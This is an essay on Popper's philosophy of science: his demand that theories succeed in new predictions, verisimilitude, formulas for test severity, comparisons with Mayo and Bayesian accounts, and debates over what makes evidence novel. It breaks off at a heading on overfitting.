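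The reasoning is valid, but it doesn't quite lead to the third requirement. A true theory would pass every test, but the requirement is only that a theory pass some. A theory that nobody has tested may also be true, although it has no successes yet. Taken strictly, the argument justifies rejecting a theory that fails, which Popper had already said in 1934. It gives no reason to prefer a false theory with several successes to one with none. Popper needed this comparison most, because he expected scientists to eventually refute even their best theories.

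Tachibana makes a different criticism: Popper expected all theories to fail, so he abandoned his own philosophy when he began to ask for true ones. This seems unfair to Popper, who compared truth to a mountain peak in cloud. A climber may never know whether he has reached the summit, but he can still try to reach it, and he can often tell that he isn't there yet.

### Nearness to the truth

Popper introduced verisimilitude, or nearness to the truth, to compare false theories. The statement "It always rains on Sundays" is false, but it has true consequences, such as that it rained last Sunday, if it did. Popper called the class of a theory's true consequences its truth content and the class of its false consequences its falsity content. One theory is nearer to the truth than another if it has more truth content without more falsity content, or less falsity content without less truth content.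 "More" here means that one class contains everything in the other and something else.

Popper used this idea to argue for the third requirement. Scientists who want to get nearer to the truth should try to add true consequences as well as remove false ones. Sometimes a new theory adds true consequences by explaining the results that refuted the old one. But nobody had refuted Kepler's or Galileo's laws before Newton explained them, or Ptolemy's astronomy before Copernicus proposed his own. In such cases, Popper argued, we have no reason to think the new theory is nearer to the truth until it yields a successful prediction that the old one could not. The phases of Venus were such a prediction for Copernicus.

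The argument is therefore best suited to a theory that replaces an unrefuted one. A theory modified after a failed prediction already has a true consequence, the observed result, where the old theory had a false one. Popper admitted this difference but thought the two situations similar enough for the same conclusion. He did not explain the similarity at any length.

Tachibana addresses this point using two pictures of scientific growth that Lakatos, the philosopher who later developed Popper's rule, had compared. In both, an experiment refutes an old theory. A new theory explains everything the old one got right and the refuting result, but makes a further prediction that fails. Another theory then explains that failure too, and so on. In the picture Lakatos named after Popper, scientists accept none of the new theories, so science consists of the original theory and a growing list of refutations.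 In the one he named after Popper's former student Joseph Agassi, science consists of the latest theory and the latest refutation. Tachibana argues that in Agassi's picture each theory has more truth content than the one before, although no new prediction has succeeded.

The example shows that truth content can grow without successful predictions. Lakatos answered that science has to grow fast, with theories predicting facts before they are discovered. That explains why somemight prefer Popper's picture as an ideal, but it does not show that the theories in Agassi's picture get no closer to the truth.

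In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that Popper's definition of truthlikeness does not work. Oddie and Cevolani (2022) give a short proof in *Why Popper’s definition of truthlikeness fails*, which can be illustrated with two truths, that the solar system has eight planets and that Mars has two moons.

Adding the truth "Mars has two moons" to the false theory "There are nine planets" gives the theory more true consequences, which should bring it nearer to the truth. But the addition also increases the theory's falsity content, because the theory now implies the false statement "There are nine planets and Mars has two moons", which it did not imply before.

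Removing a mistake doesn't help either. Dropping the part about Mars from "There are nine planets and Mars has three moons" removes a false consequence, but it also removes the true consequence "If there are nine planets, then Mars has three moons". This consequence is true because there aren't nine planets, and standard logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false. The theory's truth content has therefore shrunk.

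The same steps work for any two false theories, so by Popper's definition no false theory is nearer to the truth than any other. Newton's theory is therefore no nearer to the truth than Kepler's under this definition, although Popper had used this pair to illustrate nearness to the truth.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) explains why comparing truth content alone, as Popper was tempted to do, also fails. A false theory would then come nearer to the truth whenever someone made it stronger, even by adding nonsense. "There are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese" would be nearer to the truth than "There are nine planets". This is a problem for the third requirement in particular. Popper had introduced it to stop people from improving an ad hoc theory by attaching an arbitrary prediction, but on this measure the attached prediction would always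 improve a false theory, whether or not it succeeded.

So the argument from verisimilitude fails as Popper stated it. He wanted to infer from a successful prediction that the new theory is probably nearer to the truth as a whole, but he had no definition under which one false theory could be nearer to the truth than another. A successful prediction shows only that the new theory is right, and the old one wrong, about the particular point on which they disagree, such as the phases of Venus.

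Several philosophers have tried to restore the larger claim. Some count only selected consequences, so that combined statements like the one about planets and moons do not count twice. Others measure how closely a theory resembles the truth, for instance by how far its numbers are from the right ones. Johansson (2016), in *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness*, defends Popper's informal idea without a formal measure. Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025) reports that Popper replied that a precise definition was unnecessary. His reply is fairly reasonable, since people could compare lengths long before they had a theory of measurement. But the informal idea can no longer serve as an independent reason for the third requirement. If we judge which theory is nearer to the truth mainly by its successes, we cannot then justify demanding successes by saying that they bring us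 nearer to the truth.

Popper said in 1963 that verisimilitude would clarify his theory of method without changing it. Agassi (1981) thinks it did more than that, because Popper developed it to make up for a deficiency in his account of corroboration. If Agassi is right, the 1974 proofs brought the deficiency back.

### Independent evidence and crucial tests

Popper's remaining reason, which does not depend on verisimilitude, is that a hypothesis gets little support from a fact it was designed to explain. Le Verrier could have chosen a mass for Vulcan to fit an excess of any size in Mercury's precession, so he needed other evidence for the planet, such as a transit on the predicted day.

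Popper added that the need for new evidence never ends. When a theory passes a test, the result soon becomes part of background knowledge. Repeating the test then puts the theory at little risk, and any later theory will have to agree with the result. Scientists can choose between an accepted theory and its successor only by a crucial test, in which the two predict different outcomes. If the successor fails that test, they have no reason to replace the old theory with it, even if they are dissatisfied with the old theory.

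Tachibana replies that scientists would have crucial tests without the third requirement, because the new theory explains the result that refuted the old one, and so that result already distinguishes the two. But the new theory's author knew the result and made sure the theory agreed with it, so the result could not have refuted the new theory. After the searches for Vulcan failed, for example, astronomers had a refuted prediction about Mercury and a hypothesis that would have explained its observed orbit, and they were right not to accept the hypothesis.

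Of the three reasons, this one supports the third requirement most strongly, and it applies directly to theories repaired after a failure. If a repaired theory has had no successes, nobody yet has a good reason to prefer it, though it may still be true, or at least as close to the truth as the original.

### Agassi's objection

Popper thanked Agassi for making him see that independent testability and success are separate requirements, but Agassi did not accept the demand for success. He published his disagreement in 1961 and told Popper that he regarded the demand as a leftover of verificationism, the view that scientists can establish theories, or at least make them probable, by collecting favourable evidence. Popper had spent his career arguing against that view. In a footnote he conceded that there might be "a whiff of verification here" but said that we have to put up with it. Otherwise,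 he thought, we would have to treat theories as mere instruments for exploring the facts, when scientists also want to know what the world is like.

To test Popper's position, Agassi imagined a universe in which scientists propose and test theories much as we do, but every test refutes the theory. He thought Popper was bound to say that this universe has science, because on Popper's account we learn by refuting our guesses. Tachibana takes Popper's real answer to be that it does not, but Popper's text is less definite. Popper wrote that such scientists could go on for a time inventing, criticising and refuting theories, but that they might well eventually decide that the structure of the world was beyond them. He accepted that the third requirement depends partly on luck, and on a world that is not too complicated.

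Tachibana sides with Agassi and adds an argument from Popper's own definition of empirical content. Since a successful prediction is not something the theory rules out, Tachibana concludes that we gain empirical knowledge only when a theory fails, and that the value of success is an illusion.

This overlooks that when a theory correctly predicts something people had good reason not to expect, the result normally also shows that something else they believed was wrong. Galle's sighting of Neptune agreed with Le Verrier's hypothesis and contradicted the belief that the known planets were the only ones. The coincidences that Bothe and Geiger observed supported light quanta and refuted the theory of Bohr, Kramers and Slater. Popper made the same point about Columbus, whose voyage supported the theory that the Earth is round and refuted an accepted estimate of its size.

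Agassi could accept all this and still ask why the successful theory should get any credit. He later argued, in *Positive evidence as a social institution* (Agassi 1975), that favourable evidence matters less than unfavourable evidence but still matters because it makes a theory more comprehensive. Popper wanted to make the stronger claim that passing a severe test is a reason to choose the theory over its predecessor. Whether he could do so without relying on induction (inference from past success to future success) is still disputed. Garcia-Duque (2002) defends Popper in *Four Central Issues in Popper’s Theory of Science* and calls the accusation that he brought induction back completely mistaken. The accusation does seem mistaken if "choose" means choosing which theory to test next, but it is much harder to answer if it means choosing which theory to rely on when building a bridge.

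### From a demand on nature to a rule for accepting theories

The requirement is also odd as a rule of method, because scientists can follow an instruction to propose testable theories but not an instruction to propose successful ones. Lakatos wrote in 1968 that it is "up to us to devise bold theories", but that whether they are corroborated or refuted depends on nature. Popper agreed that scientists do not control whether their theories succeed.

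Merritt (2022), in *MOND and Methodology*, therefore restates the requirement as a rule that scientists should accept a new theory only if it passes some new and severe tests. Merritt, an astrophysicist who favours changing the laws of motion over adding dark matter, includes it in a list of 31 rules that he collects from Popper's books and earlier lists. His version is easy to obey, since a scientist can always withhold acceptance.

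The restatement also removes the apparent contradiction in calling the requirement both dispensable and indispensable. Popper used unity and testability to decide whether a theory deserves testing, and success in tests to decide whether it improves on its predecessor. Lakatos similarly distinguished accepting a theory because it has additional testable content from accepting it because experiments have confirmed some of that content. The 1924 theory of Bohr, Kramers and Slater qualified for the first kind of acceptance but never for the second. Pauli's neutrino deserved testing long before anyone could detect it, so the requirement need not discourage work on a theory that turns out to be true.

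Popper supported the third requirement, the demand for success, with a principle that the philosopher Jerzy Giedymin published in 1960. Giedymin compared science to a game against nature and held that the rules must not let the scientists always win. Popper argued that without the third requirement they could always win. If a good theory needed only a unifying idea and testable consequences, scientists could ensure that their theory was good before anyone did an experiment.

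Tachibana finds this puzzling, because the theory of Bohr, Kramers and Slater met the other requirements and experiments still refuted it. Popper and Tachibana disagree about what counts as winning against nature. Popper meant producing a theory that the rules classify as good, and Tachibana means producing a theory that survives its tests. On Popper's meaning the argument is sound, but it supports something weaker than the third requirement. A rule that scientists should accept any testable theory until an experiment refutes it would also let nature win. The two rules differ over theories that nobody has tested yet, and Giedymin's principle does not show which rule is better for those theories. To show that, Popper needs his arguments about attached predictions and independent evidence.

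Popper divided the third requirement into two parts. A good theory should succeed in some of its new predictions, and it should not be refuted before it has had a striking success. He admitted that both parts sound strange. The first conflicts with the economist John Maynard Keynes's view that it does not matter whether evidence comes before or after a theory. The second seems odd because, if every theory will fail one day, its value can hardly depend on how long that takes. Popper answered that the successes he required are the crucial tests a theory must pass before scientists regard it as an advance and examine it further.

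This answer explains why a theory needs successes, but not why they must come first. Suppose astronomers had measured Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds in 1690, before anyone had confirmed the small departures from Kepler's laws that Newton's theory predicts. The theory would have failed before it had a striking success of this kind, but its predictions about the other planets would have been just as good. Popper called it a historical accident whether a theory is refuted after six months or six hundred years. Ignoring the order and asking which severe tests a theory has passed and which it has failed is more consistent with that remark. An early failure may still matter in practice, because people are less likely to look for a theory's successes if they think it has been refuted.

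## What makes a test severe

Popper called a test severe if the theory would probably fail it, judging by everything else that people accepted at the time. In the 1950s he formalized this definition with formulas that measure how severe a test is.

### When an observation supports a theory

Popper thought that most favourable evidence is worthless because it is too easy to get. The law "all swans are white" means that everything is either white or not a swan, so a red shoe fits it, and so does a black raven. In *Realism and the Aim of Science* (1983), Popper pointed out that everything fits the law except a swan of another colour. Even a white swan need not support the law, though it may if we had good reason to expect that the bird on that pond was a black swan.

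He wrote h for the hypothesis, e for the evidence and b for the background knowledge, and p(e, b) for the probability of e given b. By his definition, e supports h if it meets two conditions:

- e follows from h and b together.
- e is improbable on b alone, so that p(e, b) is less than 1/2.

Popper illustrated the second condition with James Challis's failure to recognise Neptune. The mathematician John Couch Adams had made a calculation like Le Verrier's and given Challis the result. Challis saw a star of the eighth magnitude, too faint for the naked eye, near the calculated place. It did not seem to move, and he did not compare it with his later observations of the same region, which would have shown that it did. An unknown star of that brightness was quite likely to be there whether or not Adams was right, so Challis did not find it remarkable. A moving star would have been very improbable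 given his background knowledge, and would have strongly supported Adams.

Popper considered a stricter condition, that e should not occur if h is false, and rejected it. He thought the discovery of Neptune strongly supported Newton's theory, although Einstein's theory, which contradicts Newton's, also implies that the planet is there. Under the stricter condition, a single observation of e would prove h.

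### The formulas

In the addenda to *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper gave two measures of severity. Both use p(e, hb), the probability of the evidence e given the hypothesis h and the background knowledge b.

- Ratio: S′ = p(e, hb) / p(e, b)
- Normalised: S = [p(e, hb) − p(e, b)] / [p(e, hb) + p(e, b)]

The ratio S′ has no upper limit, while the normalised measure S runs from −1 to 1. Both always rank tests in the same order, because S = (S′ − 1)/(S′ + 1), and Popper thought neither was much better than the other.

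For example, in June 1846 Le Verrier predicted that an unknown planet lay in a 20-degree strip of the zodiac, the 360-degree band of sky in which the planets move. If astronomers had known only that there was one more planet somewhere in the zodiac, the probability that it lay in the strip would have been 1/18, or roughly 0.05. Le Verrier's hypothesis implied that it was there, so p(e, hb) is 1. The ratio is therefore about 1/0.05 = 20, and the normalised value is 0.95/1.05, or about 0.90. If an observation contradicts the hypothesis, p(e, hb) is 0 and the normalised value is −1.

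In appendix *ix of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper defined a theory's degree of corroboration by a similar formula:

C = [p(e, hb) − p(e, b)] / [p(e, hb) − p(eh, b) + p(e, b)]

The extra term, p(eh, b), is the probability that the evidence and the hypothesis are both true. Because of this term, C cannot exceed 1 − p(h, b), so a theory with more content, which is less probable, can reach a higher C. A statement that is true whatever happens, such as "it will rain or it won't", always has a C of zero. If h has probability zero, as Popper thought all universal theories do, the extra term is also zero and C equals S.

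Popper also wanted C to fall when someone adds an untested claim to a tested one, but it can fall very little. Suppose the comet in Lyra had a probability of 0.01 and the exception for Mercury an independent probability of 0.1. If the comet appears, the prediction of the comet alone scores 0.99, and the prediction with the exception attached scores 0.98. The formula therefore gives a nearly maximal score to a theory that Popper wanted to exclude.

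Vague evidence counts for much less than precise evidence. Popper compared two reports about a coin believed to be fair. In the first, the proportion of heads in a million tosses is within 0.00135 of one half. In the second, the proportion in a hundred tosses is within 0.135 of one half. A fair coin has a 99.3 per cent chance of meeting either description. Popper took the width of each range, 0.0027 and 0.27, as the probability of the report without the hypothesis. The normalised measure is then 0.995 for the precise report and 0.57 for the vague one. He printed 0.76 for the vague report, apparently because he used half the width, but the precise report still scores higher.

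Popper warned that exact numbers make sense only for games of chance and statistical hypotheses. In other cases, he thought, we can often say that one test is more severe than another but not by how much. He added that C measures corroboration only if e is a report of sincere attempts to refute the theory, a condition that no formula can express.

### Diminishing returns

Popper held that scientists look for counterexamples where their background knowledge leads them to expect some. Once a theory has passed many tests, few such places remain. He called this "something like a law of diminishing returns from repeated tests".

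Suppose an effect had a probability of 0.05 before anyone observed it and is now so familiar that p(e, b) is 0.9. The ratio has fallen from 20 to about 1.1, and the normalised measure from 0.90 to about 0.05. Popper also calculated the total corroboration of a simple law after n successful tests as n/(n + 2). The total is 0.33 after one success, 0.83 after ten and 0.98 after a hundred. The eleventh success adds only about 0.01.

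Popper seems to have no justification for the rise from 0.05 to 0.9. Ten reported occurrences of an effect make an eleventh probable only if we can infer from past cases to new ones, and Popper denied that such inferences are ever justified. His n/(n + 2) depends on an assumption of the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, that every possible proportion of successes is equally probable beforehand. On that assumption, ten successes in a row make another one 11/12 probable, which is the kind of conclusion Popper refused to draw about laws of nature.

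Popper's best defence is that accepting something as background knowledge is only a decision not to question it for now. Physicists who accept an effect expect to see it again, so a test that merely repeats it can't tell them much. Popper can therefore explain the diminishing returns of repeated tests without claiming that the effect is probably real. But this view also means that a test can lose its severity because people made a decision, even if the theory and the experiment stay the same.

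### What flexibility costs

Suppose an experiment has ten possible outcomes, all equally likely given background knowledge. A hypothesis may predict a single outcome, or allow several and give each the same probability. The table shows how severe the test is if an allowed outcome occurs.

| Outcomes allowed | p(e, hb) | Ratio | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.67 |
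| 5 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

If a test has ten possible outcomes and a hypothesis fits all of them, it gains no support from fitting the one that occurs. Theories are often this flexible because they contain adjustable parameters, which are numbers that the theory leaves open and scientists set using the data.

The formula doesn't rule out every abuse of this freedom. Suppose the seventh outcome occurs and someone then sets the parameter so that the hypothesis implies it. The completed hypothesis gives that outcome a probability of 1, so the ratio is 10 again. To avoid this, we have to count the outcome as background knowledge, which makes p(e, b) equal to 1 and the normalised score zero. Scientists can still test the completed hypothesis on other data.

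For the same reason, Popper regarded laws with fewer parameters as more testable. The law y = ax has one parameter, so one measurement (away from zero) fixes it and a second can refute it. The law y = ax + cx² has two, so refuting it takes a third measurement.

### Mayo's account

The American philosopher Deborah Mayo agrees with Popper that evidence counts only if it comes from a severe test, but she defines severity differently. Popper judged severity by how surprising the result was. For Mayo (2019), a conjecture passes a severe test only if the test would probably have refuted it had it been false.

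In simple cases the answers agree. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) expresses a severity much like Mayo's as a ratio, the probability of a positive result when an effect is real divided by its probability when there is none. If these probabilities are 1 and 0.05, the ratio is 20, the same as Popper's. (The paper says that Popper had no formal way to specify how severe a test is, which overlooks his formulas.) The two ratios agree only if h is very improbable on background knowledge. If h had an even chance of being true, p(e, b) would be 0.525, because it averages the probability of e if h is true and if h is false, and Popper's ratio would be only 1.9.

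Mayo (2006) objects that Popper's followers tell us to prefer hypotheses that have withstood severe criticism without showing that any of their methods of testing is severe. For example, a soothsayer with an almanac could tell people who know nothing of astronomy that his magic will darken the Sun tomorrow. When an eclipse follows, the magic scores high on Popper's formula, because the event was extremely improbable given the audience's background knowledge. On Mayo's account the magic has passed no test, because the almanac would have given the right day even if the magic were useless. Popper could correctly reply that the audience needs better background knowledge, which better critics would have supplied, but the audience can't learn this from the formula.

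The two accounts also differ when researchers choose which results to publish. Suppose a researcher tests twenty unrelated hypotheses, all false, and each has a 0.05 chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. If the researcher publishes only the success, Mayo counts the test as weak because the procedure would probably have produced a success anyway. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) argues that this selection does not change severity in Popper's sense. For Popper, severity depends on the published test and not on the researcher's private reasons for choosing it, so the ratio is still 20.

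This reading seems right if the researcher tested twenty different hypotheses. It would be wrong if the researcher had tested one hypothesis twenty times, because Popper wanted e to describe the results of all our attempts to refute the hypothesis, and nineteen of those attempts would have succeeded. Mayo's verdict is more useful for someone deciding whether to believe the published result.

Popper's account has an advantage when the hypothesis is a general theory. General relativity predicts almost the same planetary motions as Newton's theory, so nearly every test that Newton's theory passed would have turned out the same if general relativity were true. By Mayo's definition, those tests were hardly severe for Newton's theory as a whole. The search for Neptune severely tested only the narrower claim that a planet was in that part of the sky. This fits what happened later, since astronomers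 still accept the planet but have replaced Newton's theory. But Popper wanted to explain why physicists in 1846 were right to prefer Newton's theory to the alternatives they had, and his weaker definition does that better.

*Error and Inference* (2011), a response to Mayo by a defender of Bayesian statistics, objects that her definition assumes a gap between a hypothesis and its alternatives. If a quantity is supposed to be exactly zero but is really a billionth, probably no practical test would expose the error. Mayo can answer that a test need only rule out errors above a certain size, but the tester then has to say which size matters.

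### The Bayesian account

Bayesians give the hypothesis itself a probability, which Popper refused to do. They start with its probability before the test, called the prior, and update it using the Bayes factor. This is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the new odds. If the evidence was certain if the hypothesis was true and had a probability of 0.05 otherwise, the factor is 20. This raises a prior of 1/2 to about 95 per cent, but a prior of 1/1,000 to only about 2 per cent.

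*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says that Popper was wrong to oppose probabilities for hypotheses. It argues that Bayesian theory explains what he got right, because a risky prediction that succeeds has a large Bayes factor.

Popper's clearest argument against measuring support by probability uses a die. Suppose we learn that a throw came up even. The probability of a six rises from 1/6 to 1/3, so the news supports "six". The probability of "not six" falls from 5/6 to 2/3, so the news counts against it, yet "not six" is still more probable than "six". Popper's C gives the sensible result, 3/8 for "six" and −3/17 for "not six". The argument succeeds against anyone who equates support with final probability, as Popper accused the philosopher Rudolf Carnap of doing. It does not work against a Bayesian who measures support by the Bayes factor, which is 2.5 for "six" and 0.4 for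 "not six".

Popper also argued that a universal law covers infinitely many cases, so its probability is zero on any finite evidence. Multiplying zero odds by 20 still gives zero, so no test could then raise a law's probability. His formulas avoid this because they need only the probability of the evidence given the theory. But a Bayesian can give the law a small positive probability from the start. Popper's zero probability follows if, for example, we treat the cases as independent, which means assuming that past cases tell us nothing about new ones.

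The choice of priors is harder to defend. Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed giving simpler laws higher probabilities. Popper replied that y = ax can't be more probable than y = ax + cx², because y = ax is the special case in which c is zero. Jeffreys could avoid this objection by comparing two hypotheses that exclude each other, "c is zero" and "c is not zero", and giving each a probability of one half. This is consistent, but someone who thinks nature is complicated may give "c is zero" a lower probability.

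In a Bayesian calculation, the hypothesis that allows ten outcomes can be treated as a family of ten versions, each predicting one outcome and each with a tenth of the family's prior probability. When the seventh outcome occurs, nine versions fail, and the seventh version's odds against a rival that spreads its probability evenly rise tenfold. This only offsets the version's one-tenth share of the prior, so the odds of the family as a whole do not change. Popper's normalised measure is zero, which also means no support, and it requires no priors. Mayo would add that a procedure that adjusts the hypothesis to whatever happens could never have exposed an error.

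### Who decides what counts as background

Popper left the choice of background knowledge to "common agreement". He required that knowledge to be consistent with the hypothesis, so testers must leave out any accepted theory that contradicts the new one, and he admitted that it may be hard to decide what else to leave out. Mayo and the Bayesians must make similar decisions, because Mayo's error rates depend on assumptions about how the experiment works and the Bayesians' results depend on their priors.

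Popper misjudged the background knowledge in one of his favourite examples. He wrote that nobody before Einstein had thought the Sun would bend starlight, but he acknowledged in a later note that Johann von Soldner had calculated the bending of light particles in 1801. Newton's theory gives half of Einstein's value for such particles. Given Soldner's calculation, a report that starlight bends near the Sun is less surprising, and the severe part of the test is how much it bends.

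Agreement on the background matters less when we compare two theories on the same evidence, because dividing one theory's ratio by the other's cancels p(e, b) and leaves p(e, h₁b)/p(e, h₂b). The two sides must still agree about the instruments and what each theory predicts, but not about how surprising the result was. Popper compared Newton and Einstein in this way. He thought the eclipse measurements somewhat doubtful, but they were much further from Newton's prediction than from Einstein's, so they corroborated Einstein's theory better. A theory that leaves the result open does worse in this comparison, because it spreads its probability over many outcomes and gives the one that occurred a lower probability than a rival that predicted it does.

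## What makes a prediction new

By Popper's formulas, a fact that everyone already accepts cannot support a theory. Yet most physicists regard Mercury's orbit as strong evidence for general relativity, although astronomers had known about the excess for 56 years when Einstein explained it. The case raises the question of what "new" should mean, and philosophers have given three main answers:

- A fact is new if nobody knew it when the theory appeared. This is what Popper usually meant.
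- A fact is new if the theorist did not use it to build the theory, whether or not people already knew it. Zahar introduced this idea in 1973 and Worrall developed it from 1978. Philosophers call it use-novelty.
- A fact is new if the best rival theory does not predict it. The philosopher Alan Musgrave favoured this definition in 1974.

### Three facts that came before their theories

Mercury's extra precession of 43 arcseconds per century was new in Musgrave's sense, because Newton's theory with the known planets does not predict it, but it was not new in Popper's.

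Whether Mercury's motion was use-novel evidence for general relativity depends on how Einstein reached the theory. Weinstein (2022), in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*, recounts that Einstein published the correct figure on 18 November 1915, after dropping an earlier set of field equations (the equations that relate gravity to matter). In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso had calculated Mercury's motion from the earlier equations and got only 18 arcseconds. Einstein later gave this failure as one of his reasons for abandoning them.

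Mercury's orbit was part of the problem Einstein was working on. Zahar's original wording, which requires that a new fact lie outside the "problem-situation" behind the theory, seems to exclude it, though Zahar counted Mercury as support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) credits Michael Gardner with pointing out in 1982 that Zahar had conflated this requirement with use-novelty, which requires only that the theorist did not make the theory fit the fact. Einstein's equations contain no number that he could have set to produce 43 arcseconds, since the strength of gravity and the speed of light come from other measurements. Mercury helped him reject one theory, but he did not use it to construct the next, so it seems fair to call the result use-novel.

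The light that hydrogen gives off is a less tidy case. In 1885 the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer found a formula for its visible colours. In modern notation, their frequencies are R(1/4 − 1/n²), where n is 3, 4, 5 or 6 and R is a number fitted to the measurements. In 1913 Niels Bohr derived the formula from a model in which an atom's electron can occupy only certain orbits and emits light when it drops from one to another. He also calculated R from the electron's mass m, its charge e and Planck's constant h:

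R = 2π²me⁴/h³

With the values then available, Bohr's formula for R gave 3.1 × 10¹⁵ per second, against a measured 3.29 × 10¹⁵. Bohr had started from a different problem, why atoms are stable, and learned of Balmer's formula only when his theory was half finished. He then used its pattern, 1/4 − 1/n², to work out how atoms emit light, so the pattern gives his theory little use-novel support. The size of R gives the theory much more, because Bohr calculated it largely from constants that physicists had measured in other experiments. Musgrave would count both, since no rival theory yielded either.

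Kepler published his laws of planetary motion in 1609 and 1619, and Newton published his theory in 1687. One of Kepler's laws says that the square of a planet's period, T, is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun, r. If the orbit is a circle, the planet's acceleration towards the Sun is 4π²r/T². Since T² is proportional to r³, the acceleration is proportional to r/r³, which is 1/r². Newton used this law to infer that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so the law is not use-novel for his theory. He derived the elliptical shape of the orbits without starting from it, so the ellipses are use-novel.

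Musgrave argues that whether Kepler's laws support Newton's theory depends on which rival it is compared with. Descartes held that a whirlpool of matter carries the planets round the Sun. His theory did not yield Kepler's laws, so they support Newton's theory against it. Against Kepler's own astronomy, Newton's theory gains support only from the small departures from Kepler's laws that it predicts.

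The table adds Vulcan and Neptune for comparison.

| Fact | Theory | Unknown when the theory appeared | Not used to build it | Not predicted by the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury's extra 43″ | General relativity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Size of Balmer's R | Bohr's atom | No | Largely | Yes |
| Kepler's law of periods | Newton's gravity | No | No | Yes, against Descartes |
| Kepler's ellipses | Newton's gravity | No | Yes | Yes, against Descartes |
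| Mercury's excess | Newton's gravity with Vulcan | No | No | Yes |
| Neptune's position | Newton's gravity with Le Verrier's planet | Yes | Yes | Yes |

As the Vulcan row shows, Musgrave's definition wrongly counts Mercury's excess precession as support for Vulcan, even though Le Verrier chose Vulcan's mass to produce that excess. Carrier (1988), in *On Novel Facts*, reports Worrall's general form of this objection. If neither of two theories explains a fact, the first theory to have the fact tacked on gains support from it, and the other can then gain none.

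Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, adds another objection. Newton's and Einstein's theories both explain the precession of the equinoxes, a slow change in the direction of the Earth's axis. By Musgrave's definition, the precession supported Newton's theory in 1900 but stopped supporting it once Einstein had a theory that explained it too, although neither Newton's theory nor the Earth had changed. Worrall concludes that the precession supports both theories and so doesn't help anyone choose between them. This seems right. Musgrave's definition is useful for finding facts that help us choose between two theories, but not for judging how well the evidence supports either one.

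### Keynes's objection and Popper's reply

In 1921 John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that if a theory implies a fact, it does so whichever came first, and the order is a historical accident.

Keynes also explained why people think otherwise. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the evidence usually has some other reason for it, whereas a hypothesis made to fit the evidence may have nothing else in its favour. The first hypothesis is better supported because of that other reason, not because it came before the evidence.

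Popper replied that Keynes had overlooked how we come to know facts: we use theories to decide what to look for. Galle searched a particular piece of sky because Le Verrier's theory gave him a reason to. Popper added that scientists choose between theories in a particular problem situation, and that problem situations and the growth of knowledge are partly historical ideas, so it can matter when a fact became known. He allowed that a genuine prediction may be about the past, provided nobody knew the fact when the theory first appeared.

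His reply explains that science needs theories that predict unknown facts because people would discover much less without them. It does not show that a fact found later supports a theory better than the same fact found earlier. Suppose an amateur had noticed Neptune in 1845 and published the sighting in a journal that Le Verrier never read. Le Verrier's calculation would have matched the planet just as well, and it is hard to see why the match should count for less. It would count fully under use-novelty but not at all under Popper's definition.

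Patrick Maher's best-known argument for the value of prediction uses a coin. One person watches 99 tosses, reports the results and says the next will be heads. Another predicts all 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Almost everyone would trust the second person more about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so the second person very probably has some way of knowing how the coin will land.

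But we are impressed because the predictor had no access to the results. The list would be just as remarkable if someone had tossed the coin a year earlier and locked the results in a drawer. Worrall argues in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that Maher has found no scientifically significant way in which the order of theory and evidence counts. Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses alternate between heads and tails. We then trust both people about equally, because anyone can see the pattern. Being told that someone predicted the data is most informative when we cannot judge the hypothesis ourselves.

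### Why a fact cannot count twice

Worrall summed up use-novelty in 1978 by saying that "one can't use the same fact twice", first to build a theory and then to support it. A small example shows why. Suppose someone hangs weights from a spring and measures how far it stretches, with errors of about 0.1 centimetres. Two hypotheses are available:

- A straight line, y = ax, which has one parameter. The first measurement sets a to 2.0.
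- A curve, y = ax + bx² + cx³ + dx⁴, which has four parameters. It takes all four measurements to set them.

| Weight | Measured stretch | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 2.0 cm | 2.0 (used) | 2.0 (used) |
| 2 kg | 4.1 cm | 4.0 | 4.1 (used) |
| 3 kg | 5.9 cm | 6.0 | 5.9 (used) |
| 4 kg | 8.0 cm | 8.0 | 8.0 (used) |
| 5 kg | Not yet measured | 10.0 | 12.0 |

The curve's perfect fit doesn't support it, because a curve of this kind would have fitted any four measurements. If the spring had stretched by 2.0, 3.0, 6.5 and 7.0 centimetres, the curve would have passed through those points too, and the straight line would have failed. The line needs one measurement to set a, and the other three are tests it could have failed. It hardly matters which measurement sets a, because each gives a value between 1.97 and 2.05. Merritt applies the same reasoning to Milgrom's constant, the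 one adjustable number in a theory that does without dark matter, because many kinds of data give it nearly the same value.

Several philosophers have objected that data can strongly support a hypothesis even if someone used the data to build it. In Mayo's example, a teacher works out the average of a class's test scores. The scores are conclusive evidence for that average, although the teacher used them to calculate it.

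Worrall accepts such cases and gives one from physics. The wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of the yellow light from sodium. To find it, a physicist can shine the light through two narrow slits on to a screen, where it forms a row of bright fringes. If the slits are a distance d apart, the screen is a distance D away and the first fringe is a distance X from the central one, the wavelength is:

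λ = dX/√(X² + D²)

If two slits are half a millimetre apart, the screen is one metre away and the first bright fringe is 1.18 millimetres from the centre, the wave theory implies that the light has a wavelength of 590 billionths of a metre. The measurement is excellent evidence for this wavelength, but only for someone who already has reason to accept the wave theory. It does not support the theory, because a fringe in another place would have given another wavelength. Once the wavelength is known, the theory predicts the pattern that the same light will make after passing through a single slit. If that prediction succeeds, it supports the wave theory as well.

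The motion of Uranus was evidence of an unseen planet for anyone who already accepted Newton's law, but only Galle's sighting of Neptune also supported the law itself.

### Overfitting

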